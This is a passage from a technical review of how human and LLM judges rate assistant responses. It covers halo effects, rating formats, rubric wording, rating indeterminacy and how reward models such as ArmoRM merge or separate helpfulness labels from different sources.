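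All five model version changes in the audit also shifted severity, by 19 to 133 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably.

The exact severities and halo figures from essay marking probably won't carry over to rating assistant responses. Every ENEM essay is marked on the same five competencies, while "helpful" means something different for a coding question and a request for comfort. Many responses also contain claims that a rater can check. Even within essay marking, the order of the judges by severity changed considerably when Sunkavalli reworded the English rubric. The warning about versions should carry over better, since a hosted judge can change regardless of what it is scoring. Labels from two versions of a model are best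 treated as coming from two sources until someone has compared them on the same responses.

### Whether LLM ratings reproduce a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used hate speech to test whether a scale built from people's answers works for LLMs. Their dataset has ten questions about each comment, ranging from disrespect and insult to dehumanisation, violence and genocide, plus an overall question about whether it is hate speech. They fitted a Rasch model to nine LLMs' ratings of 5,990 comments and compared the scale with one fitted to ratings from thousands of people.

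The two scales ranked the comments in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.916. But the LLMs needed a much more extreme comment than people did before they would say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. All nine LLMs were also readier to call a comment hate speech than their answers to the other questions would predict. Sachdeva and Boudol concluded from the largest disagreements that the LLMs read the severe questions more literally than people did and applied the hate speech label more broadly.

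So a high correlation between total scores can hide differences in individual labels. If LLMs treat "helpfulness" as they treated "hate speech", their total scores could rank responses much as people's do, even if they apply the label "helpful" more broadly. This is only an analogy, because the ten hate speech questions mark points along a single range, while correctness and warmth are separate qualities.

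The LLMs agreed well about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758), but the model's estimates put that question's five answer options out of order, so a step towards "strongly agree" could take less hatefulness than the step before it. People had similar trouble with the genocide question, which the dataset's makers reduced to two options. The LLMs' strictness also depended on whom a comment attacked. All nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the model predicted, and 82 of the 126 combinations of LLM and target group showed a significant shift.

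### Where people and LLMs depart from the expected score

Cong and colleagues asked whether people and LLMs find the same summaries hard to judge. They fitted one Rasch model to ratings from SummEval's eight human raters and another to ratings from 17 open-weight LLMs, then measured how far the actual ratings fell from each Rasch model's predictions. They call the average gap "residual hardness".

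The human and LLM raters' estimates of a summary's quality correlated at 0.37, while their hardness values for individual summaries and dimensions correlated at only 0.15. The first figure is low partly because the model of human ratings combined experts with crowdworkers. Narayanan found that one LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Making that judge 64 times larger didn't eliminate this difference. When Cong and colleagues used only the experts and the seven largest LLMs, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the one for hardness was still only 0.09.

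The differences were concentrated in two dimensions. The table gives the share of summaries whose hardness was above the median for each group.

| Dimension | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Cong and colleagues suggest that LLMs struggle to rate consistency because doing so requires checking a summary's claims against the source. In support of this, the number of digits in a summary was among the best predictors of whether its consistency was easy for people but hard for LLMs to rate, though the predictions were only modestly better than chance.

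High residual hardness could also mean that the LLMs were separating consistency from general quality, as a good judge should. The Rasch model gives each summary a single quality value for all four dimensions, so it predicts similar scores for fluency and consistency. If a well-written summary misstates the article, a judge who notices might give it 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency, both far from the model's predictions. A judge with a strong halo effect might give it 3 on both, very close to the predictions. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can reflect structure missing from their model. Scores for summaries with known factual errors would help to show which explanation is right.

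### Which attributes predict a verdict

Another approach is to infer the qualities behind a rater's overall verdict. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 sources, including HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. They had 21 LLM judges choose the better response in each pair and separately say which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as verbosity, empathy and factual accuracy. The judges answered every attribute question twice, once with the responses in each order, and an answer counted only if it was the same both times.

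When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 83.6% of the attribute comparisons that counted. They agreed much less about some attributes than others.

| Attribute | Agreement on all pairs | Agreement when judges chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| Empathy | 91.6% | 87.5% |
| Final-answer correctness | 88.1% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 83.0% | 64.2% |
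| Calibration | 83.8% | 62.4% |

The low figures in the last column are partly a result of selection. Judges who care about correctness usually choose different winners when they disagree about which response is correct, so these pairs contain unusually many of these disagreements.

Cao and colleagues call the general pattern a "hidden consensus", but it depends on discarding inconsistent answers. When they used only the first answer to each question and left out the two judges most affected by the order of the responses, agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on winners. The judges seem to agree on the clear differences between responses, but not necessarily on the subtle ones. A study of seven people found 92.8% agreement on attributes and 57.6% on winners, but the researchers chose its 21 pairs because LLMs disagreed about them.

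To find out what each judge rewarded, Cao and colleagues used that judge's attribute answers to predict its choices. This gave every attribute a weight, and the weights formed a profile of the judge. Empathy had more weight than correctness in Gemma 3 27B's profile, while following instructions had more weight than correctness in Gemma 4 31B's. The profiles of different judges had an average correlation of 0.61. If all the judges had used the same weights, estimation error would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.94. The profiles also differed when the majority's attribute answers were used for every judge, so the differences don't come only from judges giving different attribute answers.

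The same method can compare two labels called "quality". In an invented example, two sources choose between answers to the tenant, and only accuracy and warmth matter. The first source gives accuracy a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 0.5, and the second does the reverse. The weights of the attributes on which answer A is better count in its favour, and the others count against it. The logistic formula behind the Bradley-Terry model turns the total into a probability:

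| Pair | Total for A, first source | Chance of choosing A | Total for A, second source | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is more accurate and warmer | 2.5 | 92% | 2.5 | 92% |
| A is more accurate, B is warmer | 1.5 | 82% | −1.5 | 18% |

The raters' labels look identical when the more accurate answer is also the warmer one, and show that the raters reward different things only when one answer is more accurate and the other is warmer. If the accurate answers in a dataset are nearly always the warm ones, many combinations of weights on accuracy and warmth would fit the labels about equally well, so the estimated weights would mean little. Even a well-estimated difference in weights could reflect different values rather than different constructs.

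Both sources also need to have labelled the same pairs. Cao and colleagues found that always picking the wordier response matched the labels 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset of AI preferences, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark. Because the two contain different responses, this may not mean that Nectar's label rewards length and the benchmark's penalises it. The correct answers in the benchmark may have been shorter. Cao and colleagues accept that the way each dataset selected its pairs contributed to the reversal. By contrast, correctness predicted the winner better than chance in all 17 sources.

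### Telling halo from responses that are good in every respect

A model that knows more law will tend to write answers that are more accurate, more complete and better organised. An ideal rater's scores for these qualities would correlate, so high correlations among one rater's labels, including those within HelpSteer or UltraFeedback, don't establish a halo effect. A simple way to write the problem is:

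score for a quality = true level of that quality + h × overall impression + error

Here h is the strength of the halo effect. Scores for correctness and tone can correlate because the true levels correlate or because h is above zero, and ratings of ordinary responses reflect both. Having different raters score different qualities removes the effect of impressions peculiar to one rater, but raters may share the same bias.

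Researchers can separate the two by controlling the true levels themselves. For the tenant's question, they could write four answers that combine accurate or inaccurate advice with a warm or cold tone. Accuracy and warmth are then unrelated by design, and any correlation between the scores must come from the raters. These invented scores run from 0 to 4:

| Answer | Correctness, no halo | Warmth, no halo | Correctness, with halo | Warmth, with halo |
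|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, warm | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Accurate, cold | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Inaccurate, warm | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Inaccurate, cold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between correctness and warmth is 0 for the rater without a halo effect and 0.60 for the other.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the general requirement that a valid judge should change its verdict after a minimal edit that alters the quality being judged and keep it after an edit that doesn't. The paper also shows why existing labels can't establish whether a judge meets this requirement. Predictors that used only the surface form of responses reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a benchmark of assistant responses. People may have voted for attractive formatting itself, or for better responses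 that also had it.

Hu and colleagues' edits met this standard better than their correlations did, and the edits remain the stronger evidence that those early judges mixed up criteria. Hosking and colleagues paired responses with the wrong prompts and found that people mix up criteria too. Sunkavalli found that scoring each quality separately helps, but this doesn't fully prevent the confusion, because Hu and colleagues' judges mixed up criteria even though each prompt asked about only one.

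When a rubric's definitions overlap, a single edit should change more than one score. Removing a step from the tenant's answer should lower HelpSteer2's correctness score as well as its helpfulness score, because that rubric counts completeness as part of correctness. A false filing deadline should lower UltraFeedback's helpfulness score as well as its truthfulness score. Researchers therefore have to work out from each rubric which scores an edit should change before they call any other change a halo effect. If a crowd and an LLM judge score the same edited answers, the size of each drop in helpfulness will also show how much weight each of them gives to accuracy, completeness and warmth when scoring it.

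## Experiments that change the rubric or the rating format

Researchers can measure how much of a label comes from the instructions by changing the instructions while keeping the responses fixed. Comparing HelpSteer with UltraFeedback can't isolate this effect, because the two datasets differ in both their raters and their rubrics. Editing a response under a fixed rubric serves a different purpose, which is to find out which qualities a rater mixes up.

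### Ratings and choices

In an early experiment on rating format, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected 1-to-7 ratings of single responses and, separately, choices between pairs of the same responses, then checked whether the higher-rated response was also the chosen one. The two formats gave different results in 59.4% of 500 comparisons by people and 58% of about 42,000 by GPT-3.5.

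In most of these mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other didn't. Ratings and choices favoured opposite responses in only 14.2% of people's comparisons and 8.9% of GPT-3.5's. In another 27.5% of people's comparisons, they rated the two responses equally but chose one over the other, which could easily happen with a coarse scale. In 17.5%, they rated the responses differently but had no preference when asked to choose, which a coarse scale doesn't explain. The format also affected later evaluations, where evaluators favoured a system trained on choices when they were choosing between responses.

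In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same 33 students on a graduate computer science course use both formats. The students labelled 720 conversations from HH-RLHF, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with two possible responses. They rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5. At a different time, with the items reshuffled, they chose the better response and recorded how much better it was. Two students labelled each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

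The table shows how well the labels agreed on which response was better.

| Labels compared | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two students, both rating | 0.38 |
| Two students, both choosing | 0.40 |
| One student, rating and choosing | 0.50 |

Changing the person reduced agreement more than changing the format did. A student's ratings and choices agreed 60% of the time and favoured opposite responses 12% of the time, close to the 14.2% that Bansal and colleagues found.

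Dsouza and Kovatchev nonetheless conclude that the two formats measure different things. They point out that agreement between students exceeded 0.60 once they removed the items on which students strongly disagreed, while agreement between formats rose only to 0.56. But removing items because two students disagreed is bound to raise agreement between students. Also, no student rated the items twice in the same format, so the original agreement of 0.50 between formats could be about as high as a student's agreement with their own earlier ratings in the same format.

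Dsouza and Kovatchev also tested whether a fixed set of difficult items caused the disagreement. They called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart. The sets of ambiguous items in each format had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean the sets were identical. They infer that disagreement depends more on the task's design than on the items. Random lapses would also produce a low overlap, since a student who misreads a response once may well read it correctly the next time. The result is good evidence against a fixed set of difficult items, but it doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of such lapses.

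Replacing the students with LLMs changed the labels more than changing the rating format did. The largest of these LLMs had only 8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about current LLM judges. Pooling the students' ratings and choices moved overall agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) only from 0.44 to 0.45.

Scores and comparisons agreed much more closely in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, but its annotators scored two responses before comparing them, so they could keep their answers consistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students had to judge the responses from scratch.

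### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

A rater asked whether a response is helpful, yes or no, may think either answer is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this "rating indeterminacy". Vague instructions or a lack of context can cause it. A forced-choice format requires the rater to pick one answer anyway, while their "response set" format has the rater mark every answer that could reasonably apply.

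In an invented example, 100 people judge whether the accurate, cold answer to the tenant is helpful. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 50 accept either. When those 50 have to choose, 40 pick "no". Two LLM judges answer the same question 100 times each.

| Rater | Only "yes" reasonable | Only "no" reasonable | Either reasonable | "Yes" under forced choice | "Yes" marked as reasonable |
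|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Judge A | 30 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Judge B | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Under forced choice, judge B matches the human raters exactly and judge A is 40 points too high. When raters can mark both answers, judge A matches exactly and judge B is 40 points too low. Judge A rates the same answers as reasonable as the human raters do, but always chooses "yes" when both are reasonable and it has to pick one. Forced choice can therefore make two raters appear to measure different things when they only settle doubtful cases differently. It can also hide a real difference, as it does between judge B and the human raters.

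More forced-choice ratings wouldn't solve this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that such ratings can't show how many raters would have accepted both answers unless raters have instructions for that case. In the example, 40 "yes" answers could come from the people's mixture of views or from judge B's. Adding a "maybe" option for cases where both answers are reasonable would distinguish the two mixtures.

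Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks. On one task, judging comment toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small ranked seventh under forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first under response-set rating. Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were also 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's were.

However, the human response sets in this comparison were estimated with a model, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers had to assume what share of people who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. They varied this share over the range they had measured in LLMs, which was 0.10 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. The results show that the format could change which judge looks best, but not that Mistral Small is the better judge of toxicity. When the assumed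 share was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure chose judges almost as well as response sets did. That measure compared the full distributions of people's and the judge's answers, not just the most common answer from each.

Real response sets may not be very expensive to collect, because in the simulations, rating 100 items in both formats was enough to recover most of the lost information. The same approach could show whether a crowd and an LLM judge disagree about helpfulness itself or only about borderline responses.

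### Criteria that conflict

A rubric can define every criterion precisely and still not determine which response is better overall. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Response B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria but no rule for how much each one counts.

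| Criterion | Response A | Response B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total for A | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Total for B | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Both weightings fit the rubric, so two raters could agree on every criterion and still record opposite winners. Anyone who saw only the winners might think the raters had understood the criteria differently.

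TradeoffBench tests how LLM judges handle such conflicts. In its first experiment, the judges received the correct result for every criterion, so they didn't have to assess any text. Under the instructions, they could name a winner only if one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Otherwise, they had to answer that the responses were equal or that the rubric didn't determine a winner.

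Without a reasoning step, six open-weight models correctly handled every pair that had no conflict, but they chose a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Whenever a model chose the same response in both presentation orders, that response had won on more criteria, although the instructions had forbidden majority voting. When Pan and colleagues turned reasoning on in three models, the models chose a winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts.

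The judges then read actual responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 conflicts, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never chose a winner in the 400 presentations. Without a rule for trade-offs, it chose one in 176 (44%), and in 119 of those it didn't state what trade-off it had made. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. Smaller judges sometimes chose a winner even with the rule. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 31 of 400 presentations and Qwen3-8B in 84.

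An explicit rule removes one source of disagreement, but it doesn't help when people and judges score the criteria differently, as they did on the MultiPref comparisons. It also can't resolve conflicts between criteria unless the rubric's author supplies weights.

People's trade-offs are predictable enough in some datasets to make this feasible. In HUMAINE, people compared responses on four criteria and chose an overall winner. When one response won on three criteria and the other on the fourth, people chose the second response overall in only 28 of 723 cases (3.9%). The same person gave all five answers, so a halo effect may have made the overall choice easier to predict. MultiPref's raters were harder to predict. Pan and colleagues inferred the weights each rater might be applying from up to four of that rater's earlier choices. On new conflicts that those weights could settle, the predictions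 were wrong in 16 of 106 cases (15.1%).

### Rewording the rubric for an LLM judge

Better instructions can help only if the judge follows them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this with HealthBench, a benchmark in which doctors wrote criteria for answers to medical questions. They reversed the meaning of a criterion and kept the answer the same, so a judge that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict. As the judge, Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check.

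This small judge behaved much like GPT-3.5, which gave nearly the same scores under five different definitions in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A criterion's wording can still cause errors in newer judges. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask follow-up questions. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a response made up entirely of such questions. The model correctly explained that the response failed the criterion, but recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna made the same error without giving an explanation. Anyone looking only at the labels could mistake this error for a different idea of quality.

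Some changes bring an LLM judge's scores closer to people's. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared scores from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with existing human scores for essays and for how well responses followed instructions. They changed only the models' prompts, adding context and three scored examples and using a separate call for each criterion. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank everything in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

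With separate calls that included examples and context, GPT-4o's agreement with people on word choice in one set of essays rose from 0.439 to 0.554, but Llama's fell from 0.527 to 0.507. Separate calls alone had raised Llama's agreement to 0.547. The instruction-following task shows more clearly that separate calls can matter more than extra text. When GPT-4o answered all the yes-or-no questions about a response at once, it leaned heavily towards "yes", and agreement was 0.167. Separate calls raised agreement to 0.464, and adding examples raised it only to 0.471. Much of the original gap between GPT-4o and people therefore came from asking the questions all at once.

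The range of a rating scale can also affect how well raters agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six LLMs scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All raters could give fractional scores, so the wider scales didn't allow finer distinctions. Agreement between people and LLMs was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale, though the scale with the highest agreement varied between benchmarks.

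That study's agreement measure also falls when raters differ in strictness, so the scale may have changed how generously raters scored without changing what they were judging. The LLMs were least consistent across scales on open-ended answers and summaries, so helpfulness labels are probably more sensitive to the scale than labels for simpler properties, such as whether two sentences have similar meanings.

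### How much a shared rubric helps

People and LLM judges can agree well when they work from the same detailed rubric. In *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on financial tasks, annotators saw the rubric next to the work they scored. For the quality of the final answer, weighted kappa was 0.720 between the LLM judge and the human consensus, and 0.567 between the human annotators. The comparison favors the judge because a consensus is less noisy than one person's scores. The study covered only 90 agent runs, and it can't show how much the detail helped because it didn't test a vaguer rubric.

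Rewriting the rubric seems to help most with factual criteria. *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark of advice on privacy, safety and security, compared an LLM judge's scores with the researchers' own. For criteria about how a response delivered its advice, the researchers also read the judge's explanations and rewrote a criterion's description when the judge had interpreted it differently. They stopped when further changes no longer helped. The final correlation was 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on delivery. Agreement with other people might be lower, because the researchers had tuned the descriptions to their own scores. The remaining disagreement on delivery could come from different standards or from inconsistent scoring, and the researchers acknowledge that both they and the judge may have been inconsistent.

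The choice of criteria matters as well as their wording. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between 1,147 pairs of responses, using either a rubric that people had written for the prompt or one that the judge had written itself. The same judges, comparing the same responses, were about 27 percentage points more accurate with the human rubrics. In many pairs, the worse response was longer or better formatted, so a good rubric would probably help less on ordinary pairs.

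These results suggest that a shared, detailed rubric can remove most of the gap between people and a capable LLM judge on checkable facts, and a smaller part on tone and presentation. This is an estimate from separate studies, because none of them gave both people and judges a vague rubric and then a detailed one. In that experiment, both groups would score the same responses under each rubric. If the correlation between the crowd and the judge rose from 0.40 under the vague rubric to 0.70 under the detailed one, after correction for unreliability, the instructions would account for a large part of the original gap.

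### Agreement on something narrower

A more detailed rubric can also raise agreement by replacing the intended quality with something easier to score. Suppose a rubric for the tenant's question scores helpfulness by giving one point each for mentioning a written demand, evidence and a court claim. A crowd and an LLM judge would agree almost perfectly. But a rude answer that mentioned all three in the wrong order would get full marks, because "helpfulness" would no longer include clarity or kindness.

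Han and Kim's main experiment shows that LLM judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. Han and Kim split SummEval's rubric into smaller criteria and found the ones on which five LLM judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those criteria without seeing any human scores. Agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 by Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts changed by only −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

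Rewriting an equal number of other criteria hardly affected agreement among the judges, so the first set of edits had clarified something. But an ambiguous criterion has several possible readings, and Claude couldn't know which one the experts had used, so the judges may have agreed on a different one. The same procedure produced no clear improvement on medical answers or dialogue. The experts had scored the summaries under the original rubric, so the experiment also can't show whether the new wording would have shifted people's scores in the same direction as the judges' scores.

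A person's scores can shift when a checklist replaces an overall judgment. In the instruction-following data that Huynh and colleagues used, experts gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and also answered yes-or-no questions about each requirement. The overall score and the share of "yes" answers had a Kendall's tau of only about 0.53 to 0.55. Random error explains some of the disagreement, but the share of "yes" answers also gives a minor formatting request as much weight as the main task.

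A narrower label isn't necessarily worse. A developer who wants to know only whether legal advice is accurate should prefer a precise accuracy rubric to a vague helpfulness rubric, as long as nobody later treats its scores as measures of helpfulness. If a label is still meant to capture overall helpfulness, the developer could ask a sample of users for overall judgments and check whether the new rubric predicts them better than the old one. Han and Kim similarly recommend repairing rubrics by using disagreement among judges to find the unclear criteria, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

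## What merging or separating labels does to the training target

A better rubric only helps with future ratings, but developers also have to train on existing labels. When two datasets both have a "helpfulness" column, developers can train one head on both columns (merging) or give each source its own head (separating). In either case, the loss function determines what a head learns, so developers can work out much of the difference on paper.

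### What one head learns from two sources

Suppose many people and many runs of GPT-4 have scored the same response. A merged head receives the text with no record of who gave which score, so it can make only one prediction, f. Under squared loss, the best f is the average of all the scores. Grouping them by source gives:

f(prompt, response) = Σ P(s | prompt, response) × m_s(prompt, response)

The sum is over sources, m_s is the mean score that source s gives the response, and P(s | prompt, response) is the probability that a label on this text came from s. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback score different responses, but a reward model makes similar predictions for similar texts, so it averages their scores across similar responses in much the same way.

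The ArmoRM team trained on about 35,000 examples from HelpSteer, scored by people, and 240,000 from UltraFeedback, scored by GPT-4. If they had merged the two helpfulness labels and the text gave no clue to its source, people's scores would have had 12.7% of the weight in the training target and GPT-4's would have had 87.3%.

| Response | People's mean score | GPT-4's mean score | Merged target |
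|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.59 |

The merged head would rank B higher, although people prefer A and GPT-4 scores B only slightly higher. Response A would rank higher only if people's scores had more than 25% of the weight, which would take over 80,000 human-rated examples. GPT-4's scores count almost seven times as much as people's only because the dataset has more of them.

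Bradley-Terry training on pairs has a similar effect. If people choose A 80% of the time and GPT-4 chooses it 30% of the time, the best-fitting probability that A is chosen is 36%. Pairs do avoid the problem of differing strictness, because a source that is equally strict with both responses still chooses the same winner.

Developers merge pairs from quite different sources. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a pool of 82,000 pairs for one reward model, including 10,000 from HelpSteer2, 40,000 from HelpSteer3 and others the team generated. For some of the generated pairs, the team had a strong model answer a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and used its answer as the worse response. In those pairs, the better response is the one that stays on topic, while in HelpSteer3 it is the one a person preferred overall.

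Developers don't have to weight labels by data volume. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies "dataweighting" to reward models, partly because preference data often relies on LLM judges and comes from many places. The method uses a target dataset as well as the training data. If the target consists of human choices, weighting could give human labels more influence than their numbers alone would, but the developer still has to decide whose choices to use.

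### When the text gives away the source

The weights in the merged average can also change between responses. By Bayes' rule, P(s | prompt, response) is proportional to the number of examples from source s multiplied by how common such a text is among those examples. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* that a single language model wrote HelpSteer's responses. UltraFeedback's came from Cui and colleagues' pool of 17 models. A reward model may therefore learn differences in style between the two datasets.

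Suppose A and B are both written in a style three times as common in HelpSteer as in UltraFeedback. People's share of the weight rises from 13% to 30%, and the merged targets become 0.59 for A and 0.57 for B. This reverses the ranking, even though each source's ratings of A and B stay the same.

Clues to a response's source can bias the reward even when both sources measure the same construct. If GPT-4 scores everything 0.1 higher than people do, the reward model will score a response that looks like UltraFeedback's up to 0.1 higher than an equally good one that looks like HelpSteer's. Reinforcement learning could then push the assistant towards the style of the more generously scored dataset.

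### How ArmoRM keeps the labels apart

ArmoRM has 19 heads, which its developers call objectives, and training data from eight datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability |
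| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safety |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One general score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | One judge score |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following head |

Wang, Xiong and colleagues first rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1. A HelpSteer score of 3 out of 4 became 0.75, and BeaverTails' "safe" and "unsafe" became 1 and 0.

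Combining the datasets leaves most labels missing. For instance, a HelpSteer example has five human scores but no UltraFeedback honesty score. The team computed the loss only on the labels each example had, so they did not have to make up missing scores, and HelpSteer examples did not train the honesty head.

The team separated the two helpfulness labels because different judges had followed different rubrics. For the same reason, it gave HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness separate heads, even though it considered them "quite similar."

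The team made an exception for Argilla-Math-Preference, whose ratings train the same instruction-following head as UltraFeedback's. By the team's reasoning, sharing a head makes sense only if the same kind of judge used the same rubric for both datasets. The exception can't have changed that head much, because Argilla-Math-Preference supplies only about 1% of that head's examples. CodeUltraFeedback's instruction-following ratings train a separate head.

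### Why a frozen backbone makes the heads independent

The main part of a reward model, called the backbone, is a language model that turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, or features. Each ArmoRM head multiplies these features by its own weights and adds up the results. The team froze the backbone, saved the features for every example, and fitted the heads with ordinary linear regression on a CPU. The total loss is:

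loss = Σ_k Σ_i (w_k · h_i − r_ik)²

Here h_i is the features for example i, w_k is the weights for head k, and r_ik is the recorded score. For each head, the inner sum covers only the examples with that label. Because the features are fixed, each w_k appears in only one part of the loss, so minimising the total is the same as fitting every head separately. Adding more GPT-4 ratings under their own label therefore doesn't change HelpSteer's helpfulness head.

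Wang, Lin and colleagues had earlier trained a reward model with ten heads, five for HelpSteer and five for UltraFeedback. They started from the language model Mistral-7B and trained the heads by regression, but also kept training the model to predict text, which they found improved accuracy. In a model whose backbone changes during training, the features depend on parameters that all the heads share:

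loss = Σ_k Σ_i (w_k · h_i(θ) − r_ik)²

Separate heads on a trainable backbone keep the targets apart, but each label still affects the shared parameters θ, and through them every other head. This could be useful if training on GPT-4's many ratings helps the backbone detect factual errors, because the human correctness head can use that feature too. It could do harm if people value a kind of tact that GPT-4's ratings don't reflect. Most of the labels wouldn't depend on tact, so the backbone might devote less of its capacity to it.

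ArmoRM's sources probably influenced each other too, but at an earlier stage. Its backbone came from a Bradley-Terry reward model that Dong and colleagues had trained. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a later family of reward models, traces both ArmoRM and Dong and colleagues' FsfairX models to Preference 700K, a pool of preference data from eight sources. So ArmoRM's separate heads seem to use features learned from merged data. If that training discarded something that only HelpSteer's annotators cared about, a head trained on their ratings couldn't recover it.

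### How the gate combines the heads again

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning usually need one score for each response, so ArmoRM combines its 19 predictions into one score in two steps.

The first step corrects for length, because most of the heads gave higher scores to wordier responses:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity score

The team chose a λ for each head so that its corrected scores had no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback's responses. If λ is 0.5 for a helpfulness head, a long response with a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a verbosity score of 0.6 gets a corrected score of 0.5. A short response with scores of 0.7 and 0.2 gets 0.6, so it now ranks higher.

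This step already mixes the sources, because it uses a verbosity head trained on HelpSteer's human ratings to correct GPT-4's labels too. It may also remove something that raters meant to reward, since a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one.

In the second step, a small neural network called the gate reads the prompt and gives each head a weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum:

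final score = Σ_k g_k(prompt) × corrected score_k

The gate can give more weight to safety when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer, and more to helpfulness when a user asks for help with mathematics. This worked better on RewardBench than using the same weights for every prompt.

With the heads and backbone frozen, the team trained the gate on pairs from ten datasets, using the Bradley-Terry loss. UltraFeedback supplied 340,000 of these pairs and HelpSteer 37,000, about nine to one, compared with seven to one among the examples for the heads. Training fits the gate to all the pairs together, without labels for which source chose each winner. The prompts can provide clues to the source, but the responses are not part of the gate's input.

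Separating the labels therefore postpones deciding how much each source should count. Suppose the earlier example has only two heads, one for people's helpfulness ratings and one for GPT-4's, and no length correction. If the gate gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.58, so B wins again. A merged head would have kept only the average, but with separate heads a developer can see that people and GPT-4 disagree and change the weights without retraining the heads. With equal weights, A wins by 0.65 to 0.55.

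Wang, Lin and colleagues made the same decision by hand. When they used their ten-head model to train an assistant, they defined "helpfulness" as the average of UltraFeedback's instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness ratings. The only HelpSteer rating in the reward was verbosity. People's helpfulness scores had a separate head, which did not directly affect the reward.

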